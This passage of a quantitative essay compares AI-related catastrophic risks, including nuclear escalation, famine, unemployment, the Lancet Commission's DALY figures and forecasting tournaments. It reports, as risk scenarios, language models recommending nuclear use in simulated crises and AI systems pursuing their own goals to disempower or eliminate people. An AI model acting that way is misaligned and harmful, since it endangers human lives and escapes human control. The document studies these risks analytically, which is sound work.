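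m = 1 − f + f × g / h

Suppose, using invented values, that h is 1% and f is 10%. If the model never recommends nuclear use, as in Jensen and colleagues' test of Claude, m is 0.9 and AI makes nuclear war slightly less likely. If it recommends nuclear use 2% of the time, m is 1.1. League and Dawson put the share of Payne's games with tactical nuclear use at 95%, and using that for g makes m about 10. If h were 0.1%, the same 95% would make m 96.

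The tests therefore put almost no limits on the factor. No crisis since 1945 has led to nuclear use, so h is probably small, but nobody knows how small. There is also little evidence on f. Leaders might ignore a recommendation to launch, or they might never see a peaceful option that a model had left out.

A better test would give people and models the same simulated crises. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers and recommend collecting them. They cite a wargame between the United States and China in which Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. That game had no nuclear options, so we can't use its results to estimate h.

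### From nuclear war to famine

ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that in the most credible scenarios for a global catastrophe, most of the danger from a nuclear war comes from its effects on the climate. Cities, factories and oilfields burn, and their smoke carries soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years. Temperatures drop, crops fail in many countries at once, and people far from the fighting run out of food.

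Xia and colleagues (2022) modelled this sequence and estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, about 25% of humanity, and that one between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion, about 62%. The deadliest famine among the strict catastrophes in Steinhardt's data killed 1.7%.

The estimate for India and Pakistan is striking because their arsenals are small. The United States and Russia hold about 11,100 of the world's roughly 12,500 nuclear warheads, and the seven other nuclear-armed states hold the remaining 1,400. The global total peaked at more than 70,000 in the 1980s. If Xia and colleagues are right, the reduction since then has not removed the danger of a famine that kills billions.

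ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins also report that Reisner and colleagues expect less soot, less spread and milder effects. The dispute is about how much fuel would burn and whether the fires would be hot enough to lift the soot above the weather. If most of the smoke stays low, rain removes it within weeks and harvests recover quickly. Better crop models can't resolve the dispute, because they take the amount of soot as an input.

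The disagreement also affects how to read the forecasts of nuclear war. Two groups of superforecasters, surveyed two years apart, gave about the same yearly risk, 0.05%, one for a nuclear war that kills 10 million people and the other for one that kills a tenth of humanity, or 800 million. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5, the second event, which is 80 times as deadly, should be about a ninth as likely. The two forecasts are consistent only if nearly every nuclear war that kills 10 million people goes on to kill hundreds of millions more. That is plausible if Xia and colleagues are right about famine, but much harder to believe if Reisner and colleagues are right about soot. Alternatively, forecasters may pay little attention to the size of the event when the probability is this small.

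### What people could do about lost harvests

The number of deaths also depends on what people do with the food that remains. In an example with invented numbers, a normal harvest feeds eight billion people, and a war cuts harvests by 60% for three years. The food goes to as many people as it can keep alive. Before the war, the world had stored enough food for four months, and farm animals ate crops that could have fed another three billion people.

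| Food available | People fed | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| The reduced harvest only | 3.2 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Plus stored food, spread over three years | 4.1 billion | 3.9 billion |
| Plus the remaining animal feed | 5.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
| Plus substitute foods for half a billion people | 5.8 billion | 2.2 billion |
| All of the above, but without trade | 4.9 billion | 3.1 billion |

The last row assumes that half the food is in countries with a total of two billion people, which keep more than they need while others starve. With the same war, soot and crop losses, deaths range from 2.2 to 4.8 billion. Stored food helps least in a long disaster because it has to last several years, but it could keep many people alive while farmers switch crops and factories start making substitutes such as sugar from wood.

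AI could also affect this stage. It might help governments distribute food or find crops that tolerate the cold. It could make things worse if false information led people to hoard, or if governments had come to depend on systems that the war destroyed. None of these effects has been quantified.

### Famine without a nuclear war

Modern farming depends on electricity to pump water and keep food cold, refineries to fuel tractors and lorries, and factories to make fertiliser. If an AI-assisted cyberattack shut these down in many countries for a year or more, food production would fall even though the weather had not changed. Transport would probably fail before the next harvest, so people in cities could go hungry while there was still food in the countryside.

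How long the shutdown lasts matters more here than how many computers the attackers reach. Engineers can restart a switched-off power station, but they have to replace a destroyed transformer, which takes much longer if the factories that make transformers have no electricity either. Estimating this risk would require the yearly chance of an attack on that scale, the share of attacks that cause lasting physical damage, the fall in food production and the number of deaths that follow. AI might raise the first two, and there is no historical record for either, since no cyberattack has caused a famine.

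Pathogens could also cause famine. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a scenario from Gopal and colleagues in which one or more pandemics disrupt food, water, electricity and law enforcement until civilisation collapses. They also cite Schoch-Spana and colleagues on pathogens that attack food sources instead of people. If AI helps people make pathogens, a forecast that counts only deaths from infection would leave out deaths caused by societal collapse or the loss of food sources.

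The links between AI and famine thus have very uneven support:

| Link | Estimate without regard to AI | Estimate of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills 10 million people | 0.05% to 0.24% a year | Limits on AI in nuclear command would cut the risk by 7% to 20% |
| Launch after a false alarm | 0.1% to 1.3% by 2030 | None |
| Nuclear use on a language model's advice | None | Rates in simulations only |
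| Deaths from famine after a nuclear war | More than 2 billion to more than 5 billion, but disputed | None |
| Famine after an AI-assisted cyberattack | Not applicable | None |

### The decline in famines

In Steinhardt's data, large famines fell from nine in the first half of the twentieth century to one in the second, and the fall is probably not due to chance. If such famines had been equally likely in both halves, the chance of a decline at least that steep would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. The same calculation gives 11% for wars, which fell from five to one, so the evidence for a real decline is stronger for famines. Better records can't explain the fall in famines either, since they should have raised the count for the later half.

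The decline in famine is a good reason not to blame AI for a high rate of ordinary famine, but it offers little reassurance about the famines that Xia and colleagues modelled. A nuclear winter would overwhelm the improvements in food production and storage that Steinhardt thinks caused the decline, and a long loss of electricity would disable much of the equipment they depend on.

The Great Chinese Famine killed 29 million people, an average of about 0.6 million a year over the second half of the twentieth century. If every nuclear war that killed 10 million people went on to cause a famine with two billion deaths, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% a year would mean an average of one million famine deaths a year, and the experts' 0.24% would mean almost five million. If only one such war in ten caused such a famine, the averages would be about 0.1 and 0.5 million. On most of these figures,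 the average annual death toll from nuclear famine is at least comparable to that of the worst ordinary famine since 1950, although a nuclear famine has never happened. Even so, about three billion people would survive the worst war that Xia and colleagues modelled, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

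## Structural unemployment compared with extinction

Unlike plagues, wars and famines, lasting job loss mostly doesn't kill people directly. Some analysts still think it is the AI danger that most deserves attention, because the evidence for it is better. Machines have replaced workers before, and researchers have followed what happened to those workers for decades, but there is no such record for extinction. AI could also cause job loss without an attack or malfunction. Butterick makes a similar point about politics in *Extinction-level capitalism*, arguing that AI working as intended could corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital.

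There is less historical evidence for mass unemployment than for ordinary job loss. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) points out that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, so, like extinction, it has no base rate. Opinions therefore vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes forecasts that range from a smooth transition with more jobs than before to almost total unemployment worldwide.

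### A comparison by expected deaths

One informal estimate is that AI has a 30% to 50% chance of causing lasting unemployment of about 20% or more within twenty years. The estimated chance of a catastrophe with hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths is about a tenth of that, and extinction is ten times less likely still, at 0.3% to 0.5%. According to the same source, a 50% chance of 50 million deaths from economic disruption deserves at least as much attention as a 0.5% chance of five billion deaths later on.

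The arithmetic is right, since both come to 25 million expected deaths. But five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. The table repeats the calculation for extinction, first with the same 0.5% probability and then with the median forecasts to 2100 from the 2022 forecasting tournament.

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting mass unemployment | 50% | 50 million | 25 million |
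| Catastrophe short of extinction | 0.5% | 5 billion | 25 million |
| Extinction | 0.5% | 8 billion | 40 million |
| Extinction, superforecasters' median | 0.38% | 8 billion | 30 million |
| Extinction, AI experts' median | 3% | 8 billion | 240 million |

Extinction ranks above unemployment in every row, even though the calculation ignores everyone who would have been born later. Unemployment is the more probable danger in this estimate only because its author chose the probabilities that way. The two factors of ten are personal judgements, and many AI researchers would reject them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment more than a 10% chance.

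The estimate of 50 million deaths is just as uncertain. It depends on a disputed relationship between unemployment and mortality, which affects the estimate more than the choice between 30% and 50% does.

### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks on the same severity scale. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

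Participants rated only the risks they knew about. They divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as now, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective measures against AI risks. Each figure below is the average probability they gave to the catastrophic level.

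| Risk | Experts in the field | No new measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 125 | about 17% | 9% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | probably 11–19% | 11% |

The range in the last row is inferred from Saeri and colleagues' list of the largest reductions (8 to 10 percentage points), which doesn't include inequality and unemployment.

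With practical measures, the experts considered a catastrophe from unemployment and inequality almost as likely as one from weapons. The one-point difference means little, given that the 95% intervals for weapons and dangerous capabilities without new measures are each about ten points wide.

The bigger problem is the definition of catastrophic, which covers more than a million deaths but also financial losses of $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy. One participant objected that the financial threshold would be reached if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 were out of work for a year, even if nobody died and the future was going well for almost everyone.

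The thresholds equate $100 billion with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. American regulators usually value a life at more than $10 million. At that rate a million deaths would correspond to $10 trillion, so the financial threshold is a hundred times too low, which raises the score of any risk that mainly costs money. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors may not be equivalent.

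The top category also has no upper limit, so a million deaths and the death of everyone count the same. Two risks with the same score could therefore have very different chances of causing extinction. The study's unemployment category also includes inequality and worse working conditions for people who keep their jobs.

Some of the coverage left out these definitions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) described a one-in-five chance of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing harm that could kill millions. The experts may instead have given their points to an enormous cyberattack that killed few people. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, study co-author Peter Slattery says the results show what experts think deserves attention, not what will definitely happen.

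The probabilities may also be too high. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks may worry about them more than other experts do, and subject experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Saeri and colleagues compare their figures with tournaments in which forecasters gave 800 million deaths by 2030 a probability of 0.01% to 0.35%. That death toll is 800 times the threshold Saeri and colleagues used, which explains at least part of the gap.

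Saeri and colleagues suggest that people can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual economic change. This bias would make the score for unemployment too low compared with the score for weapons. It's hard to say whether it is larger than the effect of the low financial threshold.

### The evidence on jobs

The labour market so far shows a problem for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, not a general rise in unemployment. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford University economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to compare occupations. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022, while employment among older workers in those occupations had held steady. In the August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*,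 young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers.

A gap of 19% doesn't mean that AI has destroyed 19% of those jobs, because the gap also widens if employers hire more people for other work. Some young people will also have moved to a different occupation. Even if every missing job left someone unemployed, the effect on overall unemployment could be small. For example, if young people in exposed occupations make up 1% of the workforce, a 19% fall in their employment would raise the unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

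Studies of the wider workforce had found little effect from AI by 2025. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 Danish workers with official records of their pay and hours, and found no significant effect of chatbots on either in any of eleven occupations. The Budget Lab at Yale's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found no discernible disruption across the American labour market since the release of ChatGPT.

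These results are consistent, because an average over millions of workers can hide losses in a small group. They are good evidence against the claim that mass unemployment had already begun, but much weaker evidence about 2035, because AI systems have become far more capable since the Danish data and employers take time to reorganise work. Public fear is widespread, but it can't replace such data. The Economist reports that the average American sees a 22% chance of losing their job within five years, higher than during the financial crisis of 2007–09.

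### How job loss kills

People who lose their jobs are more likely to die in the following years, partly because illness makes people lose jobs. To exclude this effect, researchers study mass layoffs and factory closures, where workers lose their jobs whatever their health.

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) used records of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how job loss affected mortality. Mortality was 50% to 100% higher than expected in the years just after a man lost his job, and still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later. *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) found that factory closures in Sweden, which has a stronger welfare state, raised men's mortality by 44% over four years. It found no effect on women's mortality, and no longer-run effect on men's.

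Industrial automation seems to have similar effects on whole communities. *Death by Robots?* (O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani, 2022) compared American counties that adopted industrial robots to different degrees between 1993 and 2007. Each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women of that age. Drug overdoses were one of the main causes. Counties differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than that from factory closures, but it includes harm to families and neighbours that a study of dismissed workers would miss.

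As an example with assumed numbers, suppose AI puts 100 million people out of work and 0.3% of them, or 300,000, would normally die each year. If job loss raises their mortality by 50%, another 150,000 would die each year.

The number of extra deaths over twenty years depends on how long the effect lasts. If mortality stayed 50% higher throughout, there would be about 3 million. If it were 75% higher for three years and 12.5% higher for the next seventeen, roughly the pattern in Pennsylvania, there would be about 1.3 million. Both totals ignore the workers' aging, which would raise them.

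This toll is terrible, but it is far from extinction. At 150,000 deaths a year, killing 1% of humanity, or 80 million people, would take more than five centuries. If the entire world workforce of about 3.6 billion lost its jobs and the same percentages applied, the result would be about 5.4 million extra deaths a year, compared with roughly 130 million births. In the formula from the first section, q for this direct route is effectively zero.

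The informal estimate of 50 million deaths relies on a much stronger relationship. Harvey Brenner, an American health researcher, told a committee of Congress in 1979 that each one-point rise in unemployment raised total mortality by about 2%. For the whole world, 100 million displaced workers are about 2.8 points of unemployment. With some 60 million deaths a year from all causes, Brenner's rule gives

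2.8 × 2% × 60 million = about 3.4 million extra deaths a year

That is more than twenty times the 150,000 in the example. If all these deaths occurred among the displaced workers, their mortality would be about twelve times the normal rate. No study of layoffs has found an increase close to that size, so Brenner's rule can hold only if most of the deaths occur among people who were not displaced.

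Later research found the opposite for the population as a whole. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), Christopher Ruhm compared American states over two decades and found that total mortality fell by about half a percent for each percentage-point rise in unemployment. Suicides increased, but deaths from road accidents and several other causes fell. This is compatible with the layoff studies because a recession can harm people who lose their jobs while reducing the risks for everyone else.

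Neither relationship should be extended to unemployment of 20% or 30%. Ruhm studied ordinary recessions, after which most people found work again. If nobody needed people's labour, the harm could last much longer, and a collapse in wages or tax revenue could leave them without food or medical care. The layoff studies have the same limitation and may not apply to young people who never get a first job.

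Unlike past depressions, mass unemployment due to AI might come with great wealth. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites economic models in which growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do 30% to 40% of economically valuable tasks. At that rate, the economy would double in less than four years. The gains might go mainly to the owners of capital, so the number of deaths would depend heavily on whether governments shared those gains with the unemployed. Better incomes wouldn't necessarily remove the harm from isolation or loss of purpose, and evidence from Sweden suggests a welfare state reduces the problem without solving it.

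### Unrest and political violence

Unemployment might still cause extinction through violence, even if it can't do so through individual deaths. In *If AI Causes a Mass Unemployment Crisis*, Wilkins quotes the political scientist Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who argues that AI creates conditions historically associated with the onset of political violence. Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to move to easier targets as security improves. They might threaten researchers on open campuses instead of executives, substations that power corporate campuses instead of the campuses themselves, and local politicians who approved a data centre instead of national figures.

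Such attacks could kill people, but they are very different from a war between nuclear powers. Besides unemployment, he describes people's anger at data centres built without their consent, surveillance by private security firms and government support for the technology industry. Some of this anger already exists without mass unemployment, so it is weak evidence for what mass unemployment would add.

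The historical link between job loss and violence varies from case to case. In England, farm workers attacked threshing machines during the Captain Swing riots of 1830–32. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) found that riots were about twice as likely in parishes where farmers had adopted the machines. The riots are the closest precedent for violence against a labour-saving technology, and the rioters mostly destroyed property.

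The best-known evidence on civil war comes from sub-Saharan Africa. Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, in *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2004), used changes in rainfall to separate the effect of economic decline on conflict from the effect of conflict on the economy. They found that a five-percentage-point fall in growth raised the chance of civil conflict in the following year by about half. However, these were poor countries that depended on farming, and the study measured national income rather than unemployment, which matters because AI could make a country richer while putting its people out of work.

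*Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen, Felter and Shapiro, 2011) compared districts of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines during insurgencies. Districts with more unemployment did not have more attacks on government and allied forces, and if anything had fewer. One possible reason is that poor people will sell information about insurgents more cheaply. The study covers only wars already under way, so it can't show whether unemployment helps to start them.

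Together, these studies support the claim that economic shocks can cause local unrest and, in some countries, civil war. None of them measures the effect on war between great powers, the step that matters most for extinction, so the size of that effect has to be assumed.

Suppose lasting mass unemployment has a 40% chance of occurring and would make wars 50% more frequent for the rest of the century. Clare's 0.95% estimate of the risk of an extinction-level war by 2099 would rise by 0.19 percentage points (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.95). Grilo's estimate would still be negligible after the same increase. The result therefore depends more on the disagreement about how likely wars are to become extremely severe than on anything known about unemployment. Unemployment could also raise extinction risk through pandemics or several crises at once, but the same difficulty in estimating extreme severity would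 arise with each.

Unemployment could also lead to an existential catastrophe without violence, if ordinary people permanently lost their power over governments. They have this power because governments have needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that AI could weaken it by replacing human labour, so that strikes, consumer choice and perhaps even votes would count for less. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls a version of this idea the "intelligence curse". The argument is a serious reason to worry about unemployment, but it isn't an estimate of extinction risk.

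### Why the two risks are connected

Showing that unemployment is more likely than extinction doesn't make extinction less likely, just as the frequency of house fires doesn't make nuclear war less likely. Ranking dangers by probability can help people decide what to prepare for first, but it can't replace an estimate of each one.

The two risks may also have a common cause. *ai unemployment and ai extinction are often the same*, an essay on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that they are basically one issue and would probably arrive together. If people build AI agents that do everything better than humans and have different goals, humans will find it harder to get resources and influence. As a result, they will lose jobs and could go extinct.

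This holds for the most capable AI systems but not for all job loss. A chatbot that replaces call centre workers needs no goals of its own, and companies could automate most office work with systems that remain under human control. Mass unemployment is therefore possible with almost no risk of extinction. Extinction could also become a risk without mass unemployment, if a dangerous system appears before employers have time to replace many workers.

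Even so, mass unemployment would be evidence about the risk of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of AI able to do almost any job by 2060:

| | Chance of mass unemployment | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do almost any job | 80% | 2% |
| AI can't | 5% | 0.01% |
| Overall | 42.5% | 1.0% |

Mass unemployment is more than forty times as likely as extinction in this example. If it happens, the chance that AI can do almost any job rises from 50% to 94% (0.40 / 0.425). The estimated risk of extinction rises from 1.0% to about 1.9%, even though unemployment has no effect on extinction here. Someone who thought the two risks competed for attention might instead conclude that the economists' worry had come true and the risk of extinction could be dealt with later.

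Structural unemployment could also directly raise or lower the risk of extinction. A government struggling with a depression and street protests would have less money and attention for AI safety or pandemic defence. But millions of angry voters might force it to restrict AI before the most dangerous systems existed. The studies of unemployment and mortality can't show which effect would be larger, because they all cover economies in which humans still did nearly all the work.

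## The Lancet Commission's estimate in years of healthy life

In October 2026, a commission of 35 experts convened by the medical journal The Lancet published estimates that compare very different harms by years of healthy life lost, or DALYs. A count of deaths can't show how a harm such as unemployment compares with a war, because most people hurt by unemployment survive. The estimates cover 204 countries and territories from 2025 to 2100. The commission estimated that action against malicious AI could save about 10.4 billion years of healthy life, compared with 23.1 billion for obesity.

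The commission's co-chairs were Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, and Natalia Kanem, former head of the United Nations Population Fund. When IHME (2022) announced the project, it named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and drug-resistant infections, but not AI. Murray recalls in Stanford Medicine's *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease and the Hidden Threats* (2026) that AI was on the commissioners' list from their first discussions, and that it prompted "a lot of giggling".

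### How the commission chose its threats

The commissioners started with hundreds of possible threats and kept 17. Infosalus' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives three criteria: a threat had to be able to cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there had to be enough data to model it, and governments had to be able to realistically reduce it. A billion DALYs is about twice the toll of COVID-19, according to El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear*. Fifteen of the 17 threats, including smoking, air pollution, conventional war and natural pandemics, are in the commission's main catastrophic category. One level below are another 99 diseases and risks, each projected to cause more than 500 million DALYs.

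The other two threats are malicious AI and nuclear war. Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) reports that they qualified because they could cause human extinction, which the commission accepted as an alternative to the threshold of a billion DALYs. Neither threat fits the requirement for data well. The commission had no past global AI disaster to extrapolate from, so it relied on experts and superforecasters.

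The commissioners did not choose the 17 threats by size alone. They left out ischaemic heart disease and several cancers because these already receive a lot of money and attention. They also left out asteroids and supervolcanoes, which failed the tests of probability and scope for intervention. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* adds that they considered it too early to include mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules, against which immune systems might have no defence. Neither mirror life nor malicious AI has ever caused a disaster, so the decision to include only malicious AI must have depended on judgement as well as data.

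The category of malicious AI includes pathogens designed with AI, ransomware attacks on hospitals and banks, and failures that spread through critical infrastructure. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, it also includes loss of control, in which an AI system adopts subgoals that lead it to disempower or eliminate people, even if nobody uses the system maliciously.

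Some dangers could fall into more than one category. The commission lists autonomous nuclear weapons as a malicious use of AI, but it also lists AI's use of nuclear weapons as a way a nuclear conflict could start. An engineered pandemic belongs under AI if AI helped design the pathogen. A pandemic engineered without AI has no obvious place among the 17, since the pandemic category covers only natural outbreaks.

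Murray worries most about the biological route. A natural pathogen that kills its hosts too quickly tends to stop spreading, but he points out that a designer who wants to kill everyone doesn't need the pathogen to survive for long. This removes one limit on how lethal an engineered pathogen is likely to be. It would still have to reach everyone before its victims died or the survivors isolated themselves.

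### What the figures measure

For each threat, the commission compared a plausible good future with a plausible bad one and treated the difference in DALYs as avoidable. The figure for obesity therefore includes only the harm that better policy could prevent.

| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025–2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
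| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict and famine | 9.35 billion |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |
| Collapse of international health aid | up to 1.5 billion |

The figure for mental health comes from Mixnews' *Ожирение, ядерная война и ИИ* (2026). CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* puts natural pandemics at about the same level as malicious AI. That comparison may be loose, because CNN says the same of obesity, whose figure is more than twice that of malicious AI.

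A figure near 10 billion DALYs for pandemics would be plausible. The 1918 influenza killed 2.2% of humanity, which would be about 180 million people today. If each lost 40 years of life, one such pandemic would cause around 7 billion DALYs. COVID-19 caused only about half a billion, so reaching 10 billion would take about twenty pandemics of that size. Most of the expected loss from natural pandemics may therefore come from a few very severe ones, but the historical record still contains far more data on these than on AI disasters.

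Mixnews also reports that the 17 threats could cause a total of 246 billion DALYs, whereas CNN and other outlets report "tens of billions". The larger number is probably the burden of all disease and injury over the period. El Espectador reports that low education and income inequality each account for more than 5% of all DALYs in the commission's reference scenario, in which current trends continue. If 13.8 billion is more than 5% of the total, the total must be below 276 billion, which is consistent with 246 billion.

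### Is the AI figure weighted by probability?

A simple test is to compare 10.4 billion with the cost of extinction. If all 8.2 billion people alive died and each lost about 40 years, the cost would be

8.2 billion × 40 = 328 billion DALYs

This is more than all the disease and injury the commission expects in 75 years. The AI figure is about 3.2% of it, so it can't be the loss from an extinction that actually happens. It could be the loss from a smaller disaster that is certain to happen, or the loss from extinction multiplied by a low probability.

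Press accounts support the second reading. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) and Infosalus both report that the AI and nuclear figures account for impact and probability. The nuclear figure includes 133 million deaths, far fewer than the two to five billion in the nuclear famine models described earlier. A 6.7% chance of two billion deaths, or a 2.7% chance of five billion, would give an average of about 133 million. The commission's figures are therefore expected values, meaning averages over futures with and without the disaster.

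The nuclear figures also show that 40 years per death may be too low. Dividing 9.35 billion DALYs by 133 million deaths gives 70 per death, more than the average person has left to live. One reason is that health researchers usually measure the years lost against an ideal life expectancy of nearly 90, which gives someone in their early thirties about 55 years to lose. The rest of the difference could come from children, who lose more years than adults, or from injuries and illness among survivors. Using higher values lowers the probability that the AI figure implies:

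| DALYs lost per death | Cost of extinction | 10.4 billion as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 328 billion | 3.2% |
| 55 | 451 billion | 2.3% |
| 70 | 574 billion | 1.8% |

These shares are not the commission's estimates of the probability of extinction, since part of the 10.4 billion DALYs may come from disasters that leave survivors. They also cover only the avoidable risk. If the best available policies could prevent only half of the danger from AI, the total expected loss would be 20.8 billion DALYs, or 6.3% of the loss from extinction, counting 40 years lost per death.

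The avoidable share of harm from AI is hard to estimate. Murray mentions proposals to reduce the risk of bioweapons by regulating who can buy the ingredients for synthetic DNA and monitoring purchases. He also thinks hospitals and other critical systems could be made more resilient. He finds loss of control the hardest problem, because AI companies argue that competition with China prevents anyone from slowing down. A single figure for avoidable harm combines dangers that governments have some idea how to reduce with one they may not know how to reduce.

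### The forecasts behind the estimate

The commission cites two sets of forecasts of the risk from AI by 2100. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, and a 0.4% chance that it would cause extinction. AI experts gave 12% and 3%. These figures match the medians from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which is almost certainly the source.

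We can roughly convert those forecasts into DALYs by assuming that each catastrophe short of extinction kills a tenth of humanity, that each death accounts for 40 DALYs, and that policy could remove the whole risk. For the AI experts, extinction contributes 0.03 × 328 = 9.8 billion DALYs. Smaller catastrophes, with a probability of 12% − 3% = 9%, contribute another 0.09 × 32.8 = 3.0 billion. The same calculation for the superforecasters gives 1.3 billion from extinction and 0.6 billion from smaller catastrophes.

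| Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|
| AI experts, extinction only | 9.8 billion |
| AI experts, extinction and smaller catastrophes | 12.8 billion |
| Superforecasters, extinction only | 1.3 billion |
| Superforecasters, extinction and smaller catastrophes | 1.9 billion |
| Experts' total minus superforecasters' total | 10.9 billion |
| Average of the two totals, at 55 years per death | 10.1 billion |

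Three of these results are within about 6% of the commission's 10.4 billion. One uses only the experts' forecast of extinction. Another treats the experts' forecasts as the bad future and the superforecasters' as the good one. The third averages the two groups' forecasts and assumes a greater loss per death. Because these methods give nearly the same total, we can't tell from it which one, if any, the commission used.

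The estimate depends heavily on whose forecasts the commission used. The superforecasters' total is 1.9 billion DALYs, about the same as the commission's figure for climate change. The experts' total is nearly seven times as high as the superforecasters'. CNN reports that the commission noted "wide divergence" among forecasters about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

### How the 2022 tournament worked

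The tournament had about 80 experts and 88 superforecasters, according to Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*. Of the experts, 32 specialized in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, while 15 studied extinction risks in general. The superforecasters had no special knowledge of these dangers.

Participants first made forecasts alone, for 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100. They then joined teams of 16, either all experts or all superforecasters, where they could see and comment on each other's forecasts. They voted for the most informative comments, and the best won $1,000 prizes. Later, the organisers formed teams that mixed experts and superforecasters. Each team wrote a wiki to explain its forecasts, then read another team's wiki and could revise its own forecasts.

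At the end, the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. The experts' median was thus six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice as high for the smaller catastrophe. The ratio was also larger for extinction in the forecasts about AI alone.

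Months of discussion understandably changed few minds, since nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then and neither group could point to results that proved the other wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute studied the disagreement in a 2024 follow-up, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. They looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

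The two groups' estimates were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, while the worried group gave 40%. Some of this agreement comes from the broader definition of harm. It also suggests that many of the sceptics had more doubt about how soon AI would become dangerous than about whether it ever would, which matters a great deal for an estimate that stops in 2100.

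### How its forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter forecasts have since been settled. In a 2025 review, the Forecasting Research Institute looked at how likely participants had thought the AI results that were reached by the middle of that year:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
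| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their low estimates of extinction risk may have depended partly on the belief that progress would be slow. If so, those estimates should now be higher.

This doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. A model that solves olympiad problems sooner than expected is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but their estimate also depends on whether very capable systems would be used to kill people and whether anyone could stop them. Superforecasters made the closest forecasts for the laboratory trial of novices, which tested what people could do with AI.

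The 2025 review also found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, including those unrelated to AI. Participants who gave high estimates of extinction risk forecast no better or worse than those who gave low ones. The results so far are a reason to doubt the superforecasters on the speed of AI progress, but they don't show which of the two extinction estimates the commission should have preferred.

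### What the comparison with obesity means

Obesity already harms people in every country, and its estimated 23.1 billion DALYs would build up year after year. The beppegrillo.it blog post *Dall’obesità alla guerra nucleare* gives an uncertainty range of 19.5 to 26.9 billion.

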